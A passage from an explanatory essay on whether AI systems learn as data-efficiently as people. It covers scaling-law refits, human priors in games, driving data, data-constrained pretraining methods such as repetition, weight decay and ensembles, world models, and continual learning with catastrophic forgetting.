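Now let N grow without limit. P shrinks to zero, and the loss stays the same if the data term grows to P + Q, or (1 + β/α)Q. Since the data term is proportional to 1 / Dᵝ, the model can reach that loss with less data by a factor of

(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the published constants, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, this factor is about 8.5.

Those constants turned out to be slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered the results of about 240 training runs from the coloured points in a chart and refitted the law. The original fitting program had stopped too early, which also explained why Hoffmann and colleagues had reported implausibly precise results. The new values, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, give a factor of about 7.

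The precision in question was that of β/(α + β), which determines the ratio β/α in the derivation. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) checked the same chart and found an interval about 0.045 wide, more than forty times as wide as the original. With β held at 0.366, the saving varies only from about 6 to about 7.5 across that whole interval, so Patel was right that different constants would not change the nature of his result.

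If one synapse counts as one weight, the brain is 20 times the size of Patel's frontier model. By the same law, a model that large would need less data by a factor of 4 to 4.5, which would reduce a 100,000-fold gap to about 25,000-fold.

The starting point matters much more than the constants. For any model, the saving from unlimited weights is

(1 + P/Q)^(1/β)

A small model trained on a lot of extra data has a large P and a small Q, so it has much more to gain from additional weights. The table applies the formula to four starting points, including two models from the previous section.

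| Starting point | Saving with the 2022 constants | Saving with the corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| Compute-optimal model | 8.5 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 15.6 trillion tokens | 5 | 11 |
| Any model with P three times Q | 141 | 44 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, 36 trillion tokens | about 1,300 | about 3,400 |

According to the formula, a model of unlimited size could match the smallest Qwen3's loss with 11 to 28 billion tokens. That is 40 to 100 times as much language as Patel's 18-year-old has encountered, whereas the actual training set is nearly 130,000 times as much. Most of this model's apparent inefficiency would then come from Alibaba's decision to make it small enough to run cheaply. Small size can't explain Llama 3.1 405B's apparent inefficiency.

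These numbers apply the formula far outside the range of the original experiments, which covered models of up to about 16 billion weights and training sets of 5 to 500 billion tokens. Besiroglu and colleagues also excluded five runs with very few tokens per weight from their main fit, because the formula described them badly. Some of these runs had losses up to 70 per cent higher than runs with similar computing power. With unlimited weights and a fixed amount of data, the number of tokens per weight would fall towards zero, where the formula already fits poorly.

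Even a good fit can extrapolate badly. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) refitted the same law to four sets of training runs and looked for alternative constants that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit. At 300 times the computing power of the largest run, the alternatives' estimates of the computing power needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146.

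Kim and colleagues trained large models on 200 million tokens, close to the amount of language in Patel's childhood. With a standard training recipe, a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million. The formula doesn't allow for this, because in it more weights always lower the loss.

The formula may also underestimate the possible saving. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) points out that it assumes a model sees each token only once. A second pass over the same text can be worth almost as much as new text, and people can go over things again too. The formula does imply a factor of ten, but only for one way of training, and other ways could save more data.

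Byrnes doesn't believe that the brain is a huge language model, though he accepts that the idea "hangs together". He points out that brains learn continually, and that the circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a transformer, the standard design for language models. If he is right, we can learn little about the brain from a law fitted to transformers.

A more basic problem is that a lower prediction loss isn't the same as more skill. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* notes that even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, seems to predict the next token better than people do, though people easily outperformed it on most practical tasks. Nobody knows what loss corresponds to an 18-year-old's abilities. A modest improvement in loss might also make a model much faster at learning new things. So it would be a mistake to divide the human gap by ten and treat the result as a measurement.

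### How much do people know before they start?

Comparisons of a single skill avoid some of these difficulties, but they usually set an experienced person against an untrained network. Knoche estimates that AlphaStar, Google DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, needed about 18 years of recorded human games and 13,300 years of play against itself to reach the game's top league, while a person can become competitive in well under a year. But the person already knows what a soldier is and has probably played other games.

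In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) used the disguised platform game to measure how much such knowledge helps. Every disguise kept the layout and the shortest route the same. A different group of 120 people played each version in this table, with a limit of 30 minutes.

| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
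| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects shown as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Objects with misleading appearances, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Decoy blocks hiding where the objects are | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Textures hiding which surfaces can support the player | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same textures, with platforms and ladders that all look different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| All of these visual cues masked | 20 | 40 |

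People took about 11 times as long when the game hid all the cues at once, and they explored it almost at random. The average time probably understates the difficulty, because so many people gave up that Dubey and colleagues raised the payment from $1 to $2.25.

This is strong evidence that people rely on what they already know, but weaker evidence that prior knowledge explains the whole gap, because no program at the time could finish this game. The direct comparison with a program comes from a smaller game, which people finished in about 3,000 key presses, or 6,500 when new textures removed some of the familiar cues. A program that learned by trial and error, with a reward for curiosity, took about 4 million in both versions. That is about 1,300 times as many as people needed in the original version and about 600 times as many as they needed with the new textures.

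If masking every cue had slowed people elevenfold in the small game too, the program would still have needed about 120 times as many key presses as they did. Prior knowledge would explain some of that remaining gap too, since the players still knew that things fall and that the left arrow moves a character left. When Dubey and colleagues also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they could hardly finish the game themselves, although they had played it hundreds of times. Some of the gap is due to the program's age, since more recent programs, such as EfficientZero, learn many games from far less play.

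### Learning to drive

Driving is a better test of the argument about specialities, because everyone agrees that the learner has a foundation. Patel says a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive. Even if the teenager's previous 16 years count as training data, he puts the total at least three to four orders of magnitude below what Waymo and Tesla have needed for their self-driving cars.

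That is probably too high for Waymo. Knoche reports about 200 million autonomous miles for Waymo's cars and 10 billion miles for Tesla's customers using its driving system under supervision. At an assumed average of 30 miles an hour, Waymo's total is about 7 million hours and Tesla's is about 330 million. A 16-year-old has been awake for roughly 93,000 hours, so Waymo's total is about 70 times as large and Tesla's about 3,600 times. These ratios are rough, because neither company necessarily trains on every mile its cars drive, and Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles.

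Knoche thinks that much of the remaining difference comes from the size of the computer in the car. Tesla's current hardware has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion weights at four bits each. The brain has more than 4,000 times as many synapses. The scaling law implies that a company that has to use a small model can only make up for it with more data. On this account, the number of miles depends as much on the limits of car computers as on the learning algorithms.

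In his essay, Knoche writes that people use 30 hours of practice to adapt to driving after about two decades of pretraining, rather than to learn it from scratch. Byrnes agrees in his comments that it is unfair to compare 30 hours with all of Waymo's data, but says his point was that no existing general learning algorithm could match a person's driving even if it had a similar background. He imagines giving the algorithm 18 years of varied experience, including virtual worlds, videos and books, and then 30 hours in a car. If an algorithm could learn to drive that way, he argues, somebody would already have used it, because it would have been much easier than what Waymo and Tesla did.

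This challenge is harder to answer because it gives the machine a foundation too. Knoche replies that his remark about pretraining was aimed at a more naive version of the argument than Byrnes's. He concedes that researchers still lack a few ideas, especially about how to train a model of the world that a system can use to learn new things quickly. But he thinks there is about a 60 per cent chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero, with some familiar additions, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. That version would need more than 1,000 times the memory of Tesla's current hardware.

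Two years of driving around the clock is 17,500 hours, nearly 600 times as much practice as Byrnes's learner gets, but only about a sixth of the time an 18-year-old has spent awake. If Knoche is right, the machine would need less total experience than a person but far more driving experience. The argument that AI uses data inefficiently depends on comparing only driving experience, which leaves out the experience a person had before learning to drive.

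Knoche's prediction is also untested. A company could have tested it by running the large model in a data centre, without waiting for better car computers. Nobody has publicly done so, which is some evidence for Byrnes, though the cost might also explain it.

### The next skill

Patel makes the same point about office work with the example of a model that needs a hundred teachers to learn one more programming language. He argues that even if pretraining only helps a model catch up with what people get from evolution and childhood, the model should have caught up by the time it starts on a new skill. He sees the same pattern in robotics. People can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations haven't been enough for AI systems to handle complex, open-ended tasks.

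Patel offers the hundred teachers as an illustration and doesn't cite an experiment. Developers hire many experts to write training material, but they may buy more than a model needs. They may want the model to work reliably for millions of users with very different requests, which is a higher standard than a person must meet to start a job. The person may also have learned from a textbook that took several experts years to write.

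Others object that training is the wrong process to compare with human learning. One commenter in the Hacker News discussion *The sample efficiency black hole* (crescit_eundo, 2026) argues that the direct equivalent is in-context learning, and says that models learn new programming languages well enough this way, within the limits of how much material they can handle at once. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* lists other narrow comparisons in which networks seem about as data-efficient as people or animals. One involves learning an unfamiliar language from a book, and another compares a transformer's vision with that of chicks raised in virtual reality.

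If a model can learn a programming language from its manual in minutes, it doesn't need a hundred teachers for every kind of learning. But the model loses what it learned when the session ends, while a person who reads the manual usually remembers some of it a week later, and after a few months on the job no longer needs to look most things up.

The remaining gap is therefore in lasting learning. Patel's hundred teachers, taken literally, would put it at about a hundredfold, but nobody has measured it by comparing a person and a model that start with similar knowledge and must reach the same standard. Driving suggests that the gap could be larger. The million-fold figure can't be used to estimate it, because that figure compares the amounts of data behind two very different foundations.

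Knoche thinks that even if models always needed a hundred times as much data as people, this wouldn't prevent rapid automation, because developers can copy a trained model cheaply. That is plausible for an occupation with millions of workers, but much less so for the procedures of a single company, which may not produce a hundred times as much data as a new employee sees. The second premise, though, requires only that the new employee can learn those procedures from the data available.

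## How far can better training methods reduce the need for data?

Each year developers have much more computing power but only slightly more text, so they could need less data if they used more computation on each piece of it. They can train on the same text several times, average several models, generate new text from old, or let a model practise in a simulation it has learned. Researchers have measured how much most of these methods help, though usually on models at least a thousand times smaller than today's largest.

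### Repeating the same text

Until a few years ago, most large language models were trained on each piece of text only once. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to measure how useful repeated data is. In one comparison, two models with 8.7 billion weights each processed about 178 billion tokens. One was trained once on 178 billion distinct tokens, and the other was trained four times on 44 billion. The model trained on repeated data had only 0.5 per cent higher loss on text that neither had trained on.

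They fitted a formula to runs like these. If a corpus has U distinct tokens and the model goes over it R more times after the first pass, the corpus does the work of

D′ = U + 15U(1 − e^(−R/15))

fresh tokens. Four passes make the corpus worth about 3.7 times its size and sixteen passes about 10.5 times. However many passes follow, it is never worth more than 16 times. Epoch's estimate of the stock of text already counts repetition as worth three to five times the data, so it has used up the cheap part of this gain.

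The formula overestimates the value of heavy repetition, because in it an extra pass never makes a model worse. In practice, a model eventually memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting other text, which researchers call overfitting. Some of Muennighoff and colleagues' models, including ones that made 44 passes, got worse partway through training.

Repetition also takes a lot of computation. With 100 million distinct tokens, the best results came from using 20 to 60 times as many weights and passes over the data as a developer would choose to save computing power. This cut the loss by more than half but took about 7,000 times as much computation.

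### Getting more from a fixed corpus

Kim and colleagues trained models on 200 million tokens of web text with standard settings. Overfitting limited how much the models could improve, and more passes over the data or more weights eventually made them worse.

Their main remedy was weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step of training. A weight then stays large only if the data keeps pushing it up, so the model has less room to memorise details that occur once. Developers usually set weight decay to 0.1, but the best value for Kim and colleagues' largest model was 3.2. Once they had tuned this setting, the learning rate and the number of passes for each model size, larger models always did better. The losses of four models, with 150 million to 1.4 billion weights, fit the formula

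L = 0.05 / N^1.02 + 3.43

where N is the number of weights in billions. An infinitely large model would therefore reach a loss of 3.43, compared with 3.75 for the best model they could train the standard way.

An ensemble did better still. Kim and colleagues trained several models that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the text, then averaged their predictions. One theory is that this helps because each model picks up on different features of the data. Together, three models with 300 million weights each achieved a loss below 3.43, the lowest a single model could reach at any size. They estimate that the loss would fall to 3.17 if both the number of models and their size grew without limit.

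To express this as a saving in data, they trained the standard way on 200 million, 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens and fitted a curve to the results. On that curve, reaching a loss of 3.17 takes a little over a billion tokens, or 5.17 times 200 million. That figure assumes infinitely many infinitely large models, which nobody can train. The best ensemble they actually built had five models with 1.4 billion weights each, and it matched standard training on 3.75 times as much data.

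They also wanted to know whether the saving would last with more text, so they repeated the work at all four corpus sizes and fitted a curve of the form L = A / D^α + E to each recipe. The values of α and E came out nearly the same for every recipe. If they are exactly the same, the saving from switching from recipe 1 to recipe 2 is

(A₁ / A₂)^(1/α)

which doesn't depend on D. A fivefold saving at 200 million tokens would then be a fivefold saving at any scale.

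This conclusion depends on extrapolating to infinitely many models, to models of infinite size and to larger corpora. The curve used for the last extrapolation has three constants fitted to only four points. With α around 0.235, the exponent 1/α is about 4.3, so a 10 per cent error in the ratio of the A values would change the estimated saving by about half. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training set is also 20,000 times as large as the largest corpus in the experiment.

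Running an ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute as running one, but distillation can avoid most of the extra compute. Kim and colleagues had such an ensemble generate text, then trained a single new model on a mixture of real and generated text. The new model was an eighth of the ensemble's total size and kept 83 per cent of its advantage. Even when the generated text came from a single model of the same size, the new model did better than the one that generated it.

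The 17.5-fold saving they report for mathematics comes from a different experiment. They further trained Llama 3.2 3B, an existing model with 3 billion weights, on mathematical web text. The scores are averages over three mathematics tests.

| Further training | Tokens | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 24.3 |
| Original settings | 4 billion | 30.6 |
| Smaller batches | 4 billion | 34.5 |
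| Smaller batches and several passes | 4 billion | 35.8 |
| Ensemble of eight such models | 4 billion | 40.6 |
| Original settings | 73 billion | 39.2 |

The 17.5-fold saving in data comes from comparing the ensemble with the run on 73 billion tokens. About half of the ten-point improvement on 4 billion tokens came from better settings for a single model, and better settings might have improved the 73-billion-token run too. A comparison between two well-tuned runs would probably show a smaller saving.

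### How small the tests are

Several groups improved on these recipes in 2026. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, studied batch size, the amount of text a model processes between weight updates. Smaller batches make the updates noisier, which seems to hinder memorisation. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, the best batch size was a third to a fifth of what rules for single-pass training recommend. With smaller batches and documents packed into new sequences on every pass, that model kept improving for 32 passes, and a model a tenth of its size kept improving for 240.

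In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) found that under an earlier recipe for scarce data, using more computing power eventually made models worse. They worked out how settings such as weight decay should change with model size, corpus size and the number of passes through the data. With these adjustments and ensembles, results improved steadily as computing power increased.

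Other groups altered the text to make it harder to memorise. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained the model to predict the next token from both intact text and text with random tokens hidden. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, got their best result by replacing a few tokens with random ones, training on half the text backwards and sometimes having the model predict a token further ahead.

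| Work | Weights | Distinct tokens | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 150 million to 1.4 billion | 200 million to 1.6 billion | 3.75 times less data, or 5.17 by extrapolation |
| Min | 153 million to 1.5 billion | 333 million to 3 billion | loss from 3.124 to 2.946 (largest model, 1 billion tokens) |
| Baron and colleagues | 30 million to 398 million | 25 million to 400 million | loss from 3.35 to just under 3.20 (100 million tokens) |
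| Xu and colleagues | 72 million to 1.4 billion | 100 million to 400 million | worth about 1.3 times the data |
| Chen and colleagues | 150 million | 75 million | loss from 4.015 to 3.805 |

The losses in different rows can't be compared, because the groups used different text and split it into tokens differently. The largest corpus in the table has 3 billion tokens, about 1/11,000 the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's.

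These gains cannot simply be multiplied together, because most of the methods work by preventing memorisation, and the benefit of doing so is limited. Chen and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.033, while Kim and colleagues found 0.8 best for a model of the same size, so stronger weight decay might have produced some of the same improvement. Xu and colleagues found that a weak baseline had made diffusion language models, which learn by filling in masked text, seem much better than ordinary models when data is scarce. With standard weight decay, the diffusion models had a lower loss (3.60 against 3.88), but with strong weight decay the two kinds of model were about equal, at 3.48 and 3.42.

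Training time may also limit these methods. Updates to a model have to happen one after another, and smaller batches mean more updates. Min extrapolates that a model with 70 billion weights could need more than 20 years of training on 10 trillion distinct tokens to get nearly all the benefit of repeating them. Larger batches would shorten the training but lose some of that benefit.

### New text from old, and text about nothing

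A developer can also use a corpus to produce more training text. Knoche describes one such method, synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, which Yang and colleagues published in 2025. The researchers search the corpus for pairs of documents on similar subjects and train a model to write one document in a pair when given the other. The model then goes through the whole corpus writing new documents, which the researchers add to the training set.

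The new documents can't contain facts that were missing from the corpus, except by luck. But ordinary pretraining treats each document separately and never directly teaches a model that two documents express the same idea in different ways. To write the second document from the first, the model has to work out what they have in common.

Yang and colleagues tested this on models with 3 billion and 6 billion weights, trained for up to a trillion tokens, a far more realistic scale than that of the experiments in the table. The method beat plain repetition. At best, it achieved about 60 per cent of the gain in question-answering accuracy that came from having 20 times as much distinct text. If accuracy rises by the same amount with each doubling of data, using the method is like having at most six times as much distinct text.

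Lee and colleagues (2026) went further and began training on data with no connection to language. They used cellular automata, grids of symbols in which every cell changes at each step according to the cells around it. Each grid follows a different random rule, so a model must work out the rule from earlier steps to predict what comes next. After training on 160 million tokens of this data, models learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast and reached up to 6 per cent lower perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. Starting with 1.6 billion tokens of web text instead helped less. Knoche cites this as a case where a better method saves both data and computing power.

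The result did not hold up well. In *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) reproduced most of the gain, a 5.4 per cent drop in perplexity, with the original settings. When they drew the starting values that represent each token from a narrower range, both kinds of training improved, but training on text alone improved more and caught up. They also found that restarting the optimiser between stages hurts a model that trains on web text in both stages. Earlier comparisons had included this restart, which put web text at a disadvantage.

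Stern and colleagues also compared the two approaches using the same total computing power. They tried cellular automata, nested brackets, an artificial task of looking up names, and computer code, but none worked better than using all the computing power on ordinary text. This held even when they had only 100 million tokens of text, so that training on text alone meant repeating it. Models forgot what they had learned from the artificial data once training on text began. Mixing the two throughout training prevented the forgetting, but didn't noticeably improve the models' language.

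The artificial data still helped in one case, when it was added to the full training on text, using extra computing power, and the models had only 50 million or 100 million tokens of text. By a billion tokens the benefit had gone. A child hears roughly 100 million words, so artificial patterns may give a model something like the head start that people have, but only when the model has about as little text as a person. Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) report gains on benchmarks at larger scales, though Stern and colleagues say that study didn't vary the starting values.

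### Practising in an imagined world

When a system learns by acting, its data consists of its own attempts, which can be slow or expensive to collect. It can need fewer real attempts if it first learns a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action, and then practises using those predictions.

According to Knoche, the program Dreamer 4 (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) learned to play Minecraft this way. It learned to simulate the game from 2,500 hours of recorded play, then improved by trial and error in the simulation without playing the real game. Obtaining diamonds takes thousands of actions in the right order, and Dreamer 4 was the first program to do it after learning from recordings alone. Earlier programs did much worse with 100 times as much data. Dreamer 4 also learned most of what each key press does when only 100 of the 2,500 hours included a record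 of the keys pressed. This matters for office work and robotics, where video of people at work is easier to get than a log of every action.

EfficientZero V2 (Wang and colleagues, 2024) learns each Atari game from only about two hours of real play. Before each move, it simulates a few possible actions and spends most of its computation on the promising ones. It also reanalyzes earlier play with its latest model, so it can keep learning from the same two hours. On a scale where 1 is a human player's score, its median over 26 games was 1.29 and its mean was 2.43. But it beat the human score on only 15 of the games, and a few very high scores pulled up the mean.

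| Game | EfficientZero V2 | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Crazy Climber | 112,000 | 36,000 |
| Asterix | 62,000 | 8,500 |
| Demon Attack | 23,000 | 2,000 |
| Alien | 1,500 | 7,100 |
| Seaquest | 2,000 | 42,000 |
| Private Eye | 100 | 70,000 |

The program does well in games that require quick reactions and award points often. It fails in games that require exploring a large map or following a long plan before any reward. A person playing Private Eye, a detective game, already has some idea of what a detective does. A world model can't supply that knowledge, because it predicts only what the program has already come across.

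Byrnes doubts that these programs are good evidence about how efficiently people learn. A person who replays a memory pays little attention to anything else, so mental practice replaces new experience, whereas a program can play millions of imagined games on top of its real ones. He accepts that the methods help anyone with plenty of computing power and little data. Developers who want to teach a model a speciality are in that position.

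Language models don't yet train like this. Their reinforcement learning uses complete attempts at real tasks, and Knoche writes that nobody has demonstrated a world model broad enough for all the work they do. They hardly need one for programming, since running the code takes less work than predicting the result. A world model would help most with jobs where a real attempt takes weeks or involves other people, but those jobs are also the hardest to simulate from existing data. Developers have started by simulating users.

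### How much of the human gap this closes

Kim and colleagues' best recipe uses 200 million tokens, roughly the amount of language Patel's 18-year-old has encountered, to train a model about as good as a standard one trained on a billion tokens. Training Olmo 3, which is good at high-school mathematics, took about 6 trillion.

On the very generous assumption that repetition makes text worth 16 times as much and that the extrapolated fivefold gain multiplies this, the two would together reduce the need for data by a factor of about 80. Frontier training sets are 100,000 times larger than a person's language input, so a gap of more than 1,000-fold would remain. Overtraining explains some of that gap, but better training methods have not brought models trained from scratch close to human efficiency.

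Better training methods bring models closer to human data efficiency when a model already has a foundation, which is the case that matters for specialities. If a model needs a hundred times as much data as a person to learn a new skill, the mathematics result, taken at face value, would cut that to about six times. But the training still used four billion tokens of mathematics, about 20 times all the language that Patel's 18-year-old has ever encountered, and the ensemble still averaged only about 40 per cent on the tests.

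### Did past progress come from better learning or better data?

Patel doubts that models have become much more data-efficient over the last few years, and thinks developers have mostly given them more and better data. His evidence is how quickly other developers catch up with the leaders. Epoch reported that open models, whose weights anyone can download, are only about four months behind the best closed ones. Followers can train on answers collected through a leading model's public interface, but they can't get its architecture or training tricks that way. Patel argues that catching up would be harder if the tricks were responsible for most of the progress.

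Kim and colleagues' distillation experiment is a small test of his argument, and the result counts against it. Their ensemble used the same data as a single model, so it did better because of how they had trained it. Yet an ordinary model gained most of that advantage just by training on text the ensemble had generated. So a follower can copy the results of a better method without knowing the method, and would catch up quickly whether the leader had better data or better algorithms. Many of the methods are also public. Baron, Stern and their colleagues all used Muon, a recent published method for updating weights.

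Patel may still be right about where the progress came from. Many estimates of algorithmic progress measure how much less computing power it takes to reach a given level of ability, and Forethought thinks a large part of that saving could come from better data. It also says it is unclear how much more data-efficient training has become. Knoche adds that developers had little reason to work on data efficiency, because new text was cheaper than getting more out of old text. The experiments with weight decay support him. Raising weight decay, a familiar setting, and retuning the other settings to match roughly halved the data that small models needed. Researchers would probably have found this earlier if data had been scarce.

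To settle the question, someone would have to train models with an old recipe and a new one, each on both old and new text, at a scale close to the frontier. The companies best able to do this publish little about their data or methods.

### Could AI systems invent a better learner?

If known methods leave most of the gap open, closing it will take new ideas. Forethought expects AI systems to supply them. It predicts that AI will become as good as people at AI research, then speed up that research inside data centres, and eventually design a learning algorithm at least as data-efficient as a person.

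Forethought argues that an algorithm developed on coding and mathematics problems could also be useful in a hospital or a factory, and that people who doubt this confuse trained networks with the algorithms that train them. The AlphaZero algorithm can learn either chess or Go, even though a network that has learned chess can't play Go. The transformer was designed to process text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved for life on the savanna, and people now use it to study string theory.

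These examples show that a learning algorithm can work in many domains, but not that it stays efficient in them. AlphaZero learned from tens of millions of games against itself. EfficientZero V2 is very data-efficient in Crazy Climber but performs very poorly in Private Eye, though both are Atari games. Only the human example shows efficiency carrying over to very different subjects. Forethought proposes a sensible test of this, in which researchers develop an algorithm on some digital tasks and measure how quickly it learns quite different ones, such as accounting software or an online game.

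A deeper objection is that the plan depends on the ability it is supposed to produce. Research requires learning from a few experiments about things nobody has written up, and today's models are bad at learning from small amounts of data. Patel raises this problem but leaves it for a later essay. Forethought also takes it seriously and calls it a paradigm tax. Models know today's techniques from millions of posts, tutorials and programs, but a technique that an AI system invented last week would have no such literature. AI systems doing research might match people on the old techniques but fall behind them on the systems' own inventions. Forethought thinks the systems could make up for this by writing many examples for later models to train on, though this would slow them somewhat.

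But a search can find an efficient learner without learning efficiently itself, as evolution did, so the plan isn't circular. Data efficiency also suits automated research unusually well, because a program can hold the text fixed and score each new training recipe by its loss. Stern and colleagues have already used a language model to choose some of their training settings, and found that it needed fewer trials than a standard statistical method.

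Their main result also suggests a problem with such a search. A system that tried thousands of ideas on small models would find many that looked good only because the baseline was badly tuned, or that stopped working at a billion tokens. Ruling these out takes large training runs, and computing power would grow slowly during the rapid progress Forethought envisions. Forethought concedes that progress might not accelerate if the value of many improvements only becomes clear at large scale, but it classes this as a shortage of computing power rather than data.

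Forethought is also unsure whether a model trained from scratch will ever learn as efficiently from data as a person does. It is more confident about in-context learning, which already needs far less data. That confidence depends on the model being able to build new internal representations as it works, instead of relying on a list of words.

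## What is continual learning, and why does the argument depend on it?

The third premise is that continual learning would let a system add one speciality after another. Continual learning and data efficiency are separate properties, and the argument requires a system with both. A shop's recommendation program that updates its weights every night may keep learning for years, yet need a million clicks to learn each new fashion. A chatbot that uses an unfamiliar word correctly after one example learns efficiently, but it doesn't retain the word for the next session.

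To see why, suppose a developer trains a foundation on F tokens and then adds n specialities of s tokens each, one at a time. If every addition means retraining on everything so far, the additions require processing

nF + s × n(n + 1) / 2

tokens. If the system learns continually, they require only n × s. Take F as 33 trillion, the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training set, and add 1,000 specialities of a billion tokens each. Retraining processes about 33,500 trillion tokens, while continual learning processes one trillion.

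Almost all of the larger figure comes from going over the foundation again, so a more data-efficient learner would hardly reduce it. But continual learning isn't enough either, because if each speciality took a trillion tokens, all thousand specialities would take 1,000 trillion, more than three times Epoch's estimate of the stock of public text.

The comparison makes retraining look a little worse than it is. Going over old text again uses computing power but no new data, and a developer could save up all thousand specialities and add them in a single run of 34 trillion tokens, though users would have to wait for it.

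### Keeping new knowledge outside the weights

When a transformer reads its input, it stores two sets of numbers for each token, a key and a value. To predict the next token, it compares the current position with the stored keys and draws on the values of the closest matches. This lets it retrieve the exact wording of a manual it read an hour ago. But the store grows with every token and takes up scarce memory on the chips. The software normally discards it after the session.

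Some designs compress the input into a memory of fixed size instead. Zhang, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning*, treat each change to such a memory as a small step of learning. The memory consists of fast weights, which the model adjusts at each token to predict that token's value from the previous token's key. The computation per token stays steady however long the text is, but newer material displaces older material.

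*Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (2026) describes a model that makes several passes to refine its fast weights before discarding a stretch of text. More passes made it better at problems that took several steps of reasoning about the discarded text. The evidence comes from fairly small models tested on artificial tasks and one mathematics benchmark.

A simpler method is to save notes, documents and old conversations as ordinary text. When a new task begins, a search program finds the passages that seem relevant and adds them to the input. Storage is cheap, and the text lasts until someone deletes it. But each passage takes up room in the input every time the model uses it, and the method fails if the search misses the right note or nobody wrote one.

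Coding assistants also summarise a long conversation when it no longer fits in the model's input, and later summarise the summary. Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment*, measured how much information survives. They had a language model generate ten long conversations about software projects and 1,146 questions about them. They summarised each conversation to a sixth of its length, added about 60,000 tokens of new work, and repeated this twice more. For comparison, they trained a copy of a small model on each project and tested it with only the question in its input. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

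| What the model had to go on | User's preferences | Corrected mistakes | Project facts | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.8 | 9.1 | 7.7 | 11.8 |
| Summary after three rounds | 62.0 | 36.3 | 31.5 | 36.8 |
| Newly trained weights | 94.3 | 74.6 | 78.2 | 80.4 |
| The whole original conversation | 91.1 | 93.0 | 89.3 | 90.1 |

The first summary did most of the damage, taking the overall score from 90.1 per cent to 43.2.

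The design somewhat favours the trained copies. The same language model wrote the conversations, the training material and the questions, and the training material had the same short question-and-answer format as the test. None of the four conditions included a search over the saved conversations, which would have kept their exact wording.

### Why networks forget

Fine-tuning is further training on new material. Developers can adjust all the model's weights, but then they have to store a full copy of the model for every version. Dennis and colleagues instead used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. For example, a table of weights with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA might add to it the product of two smaller tables, one with 4,096 rows and 16 columns and one with 16 rows and 4,096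 columns. The developer then trains and stores only 131,072 numbers, 128 times fewer.

Fine-tuning can wipe out a model's old abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. To see how, suppose a program uses two weights, *a* and *b*, to predict how many days a parcel will take. It predicts *a* days for a domestic parcel and *a* + *b* days for an overseas one. Domestic parcels take one day and overseas parcels take ten, so the right weights are *a* = 1 and *b* = 9.

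The program starts with both weights at zero and trains only on overseas parcels. Each correction raises both weights equally, so it ends up with a = 5 and b = 5, which correctly predicts ten days. Then it trains only on domestic parcels. These involve only a, which falls from 5 to 1, and the program now predicts six days for an overseas parcel. Weights of a = 1 and b = 9 would have fit both kinds of parcel, but nothing in the domestic data showed that b should rise to make up for the fall in a.

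Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated the problem in 1989. They taught a small network 17 sums that involve adding one until it got them all right, then sums that involve adding two. After a single round of the new sums, it could no longer answer the old ones properly.

A common remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training. If the parcel program is trained on overseas parcels again, both weights rise by 2, to a = 3 and b = 7. Another round of domestic parcels brings a back to 1, and the prediction for overseas parcels is then eight days instead of six. Each further round of overseas and then domestic parcels halves the remaining error.

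To replay old data, the developer must still have it. In Quanta Magazine's *The Computer Scientist Challenging AI to Learn Better*, Christopher Kanan points out that replay requires storing something about every task the network has learned, and that it is unclear what to store. A language model can instead replay text it generates itself, but then it also trains on its own mistakes.

Elastic weight consolidation needs no old examples during the new training. It estimates how much each weight mattered for earlier tasks and adds a penalty for moving the important ones. In the parcel example, both weights matter equally for overseas parcels, so moving either one away from 5 carries the same penalty. If the penalty on a counts as much as the error on domestic parcels, a settles at 3, halfway between 5 and 1, and b stays at 5. The program then predicts three days for domestic parcels and eight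 for overseas ones, which is two days off for each. The penalty reduces forgetting by limiting how much the program learns about domestic parcels.

LoRA avoids this trade-off if the developer trains a separate addition for each speciality, because removing the addition restores the original model. But something then has to choose the right addition for each request. A model with accounting in one addition and tax law in another may also be unable to combine knowledge from both.

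Kanan is more interested in how past learning makes future learning more efficient than in forgetting, which he doesn't think is the biggest open problem. Solving that would mean continual learning also improved data efficiency, because learning one speciality would help the system learn the next from less data. Adding specialities separately doesn't provide this benefit.

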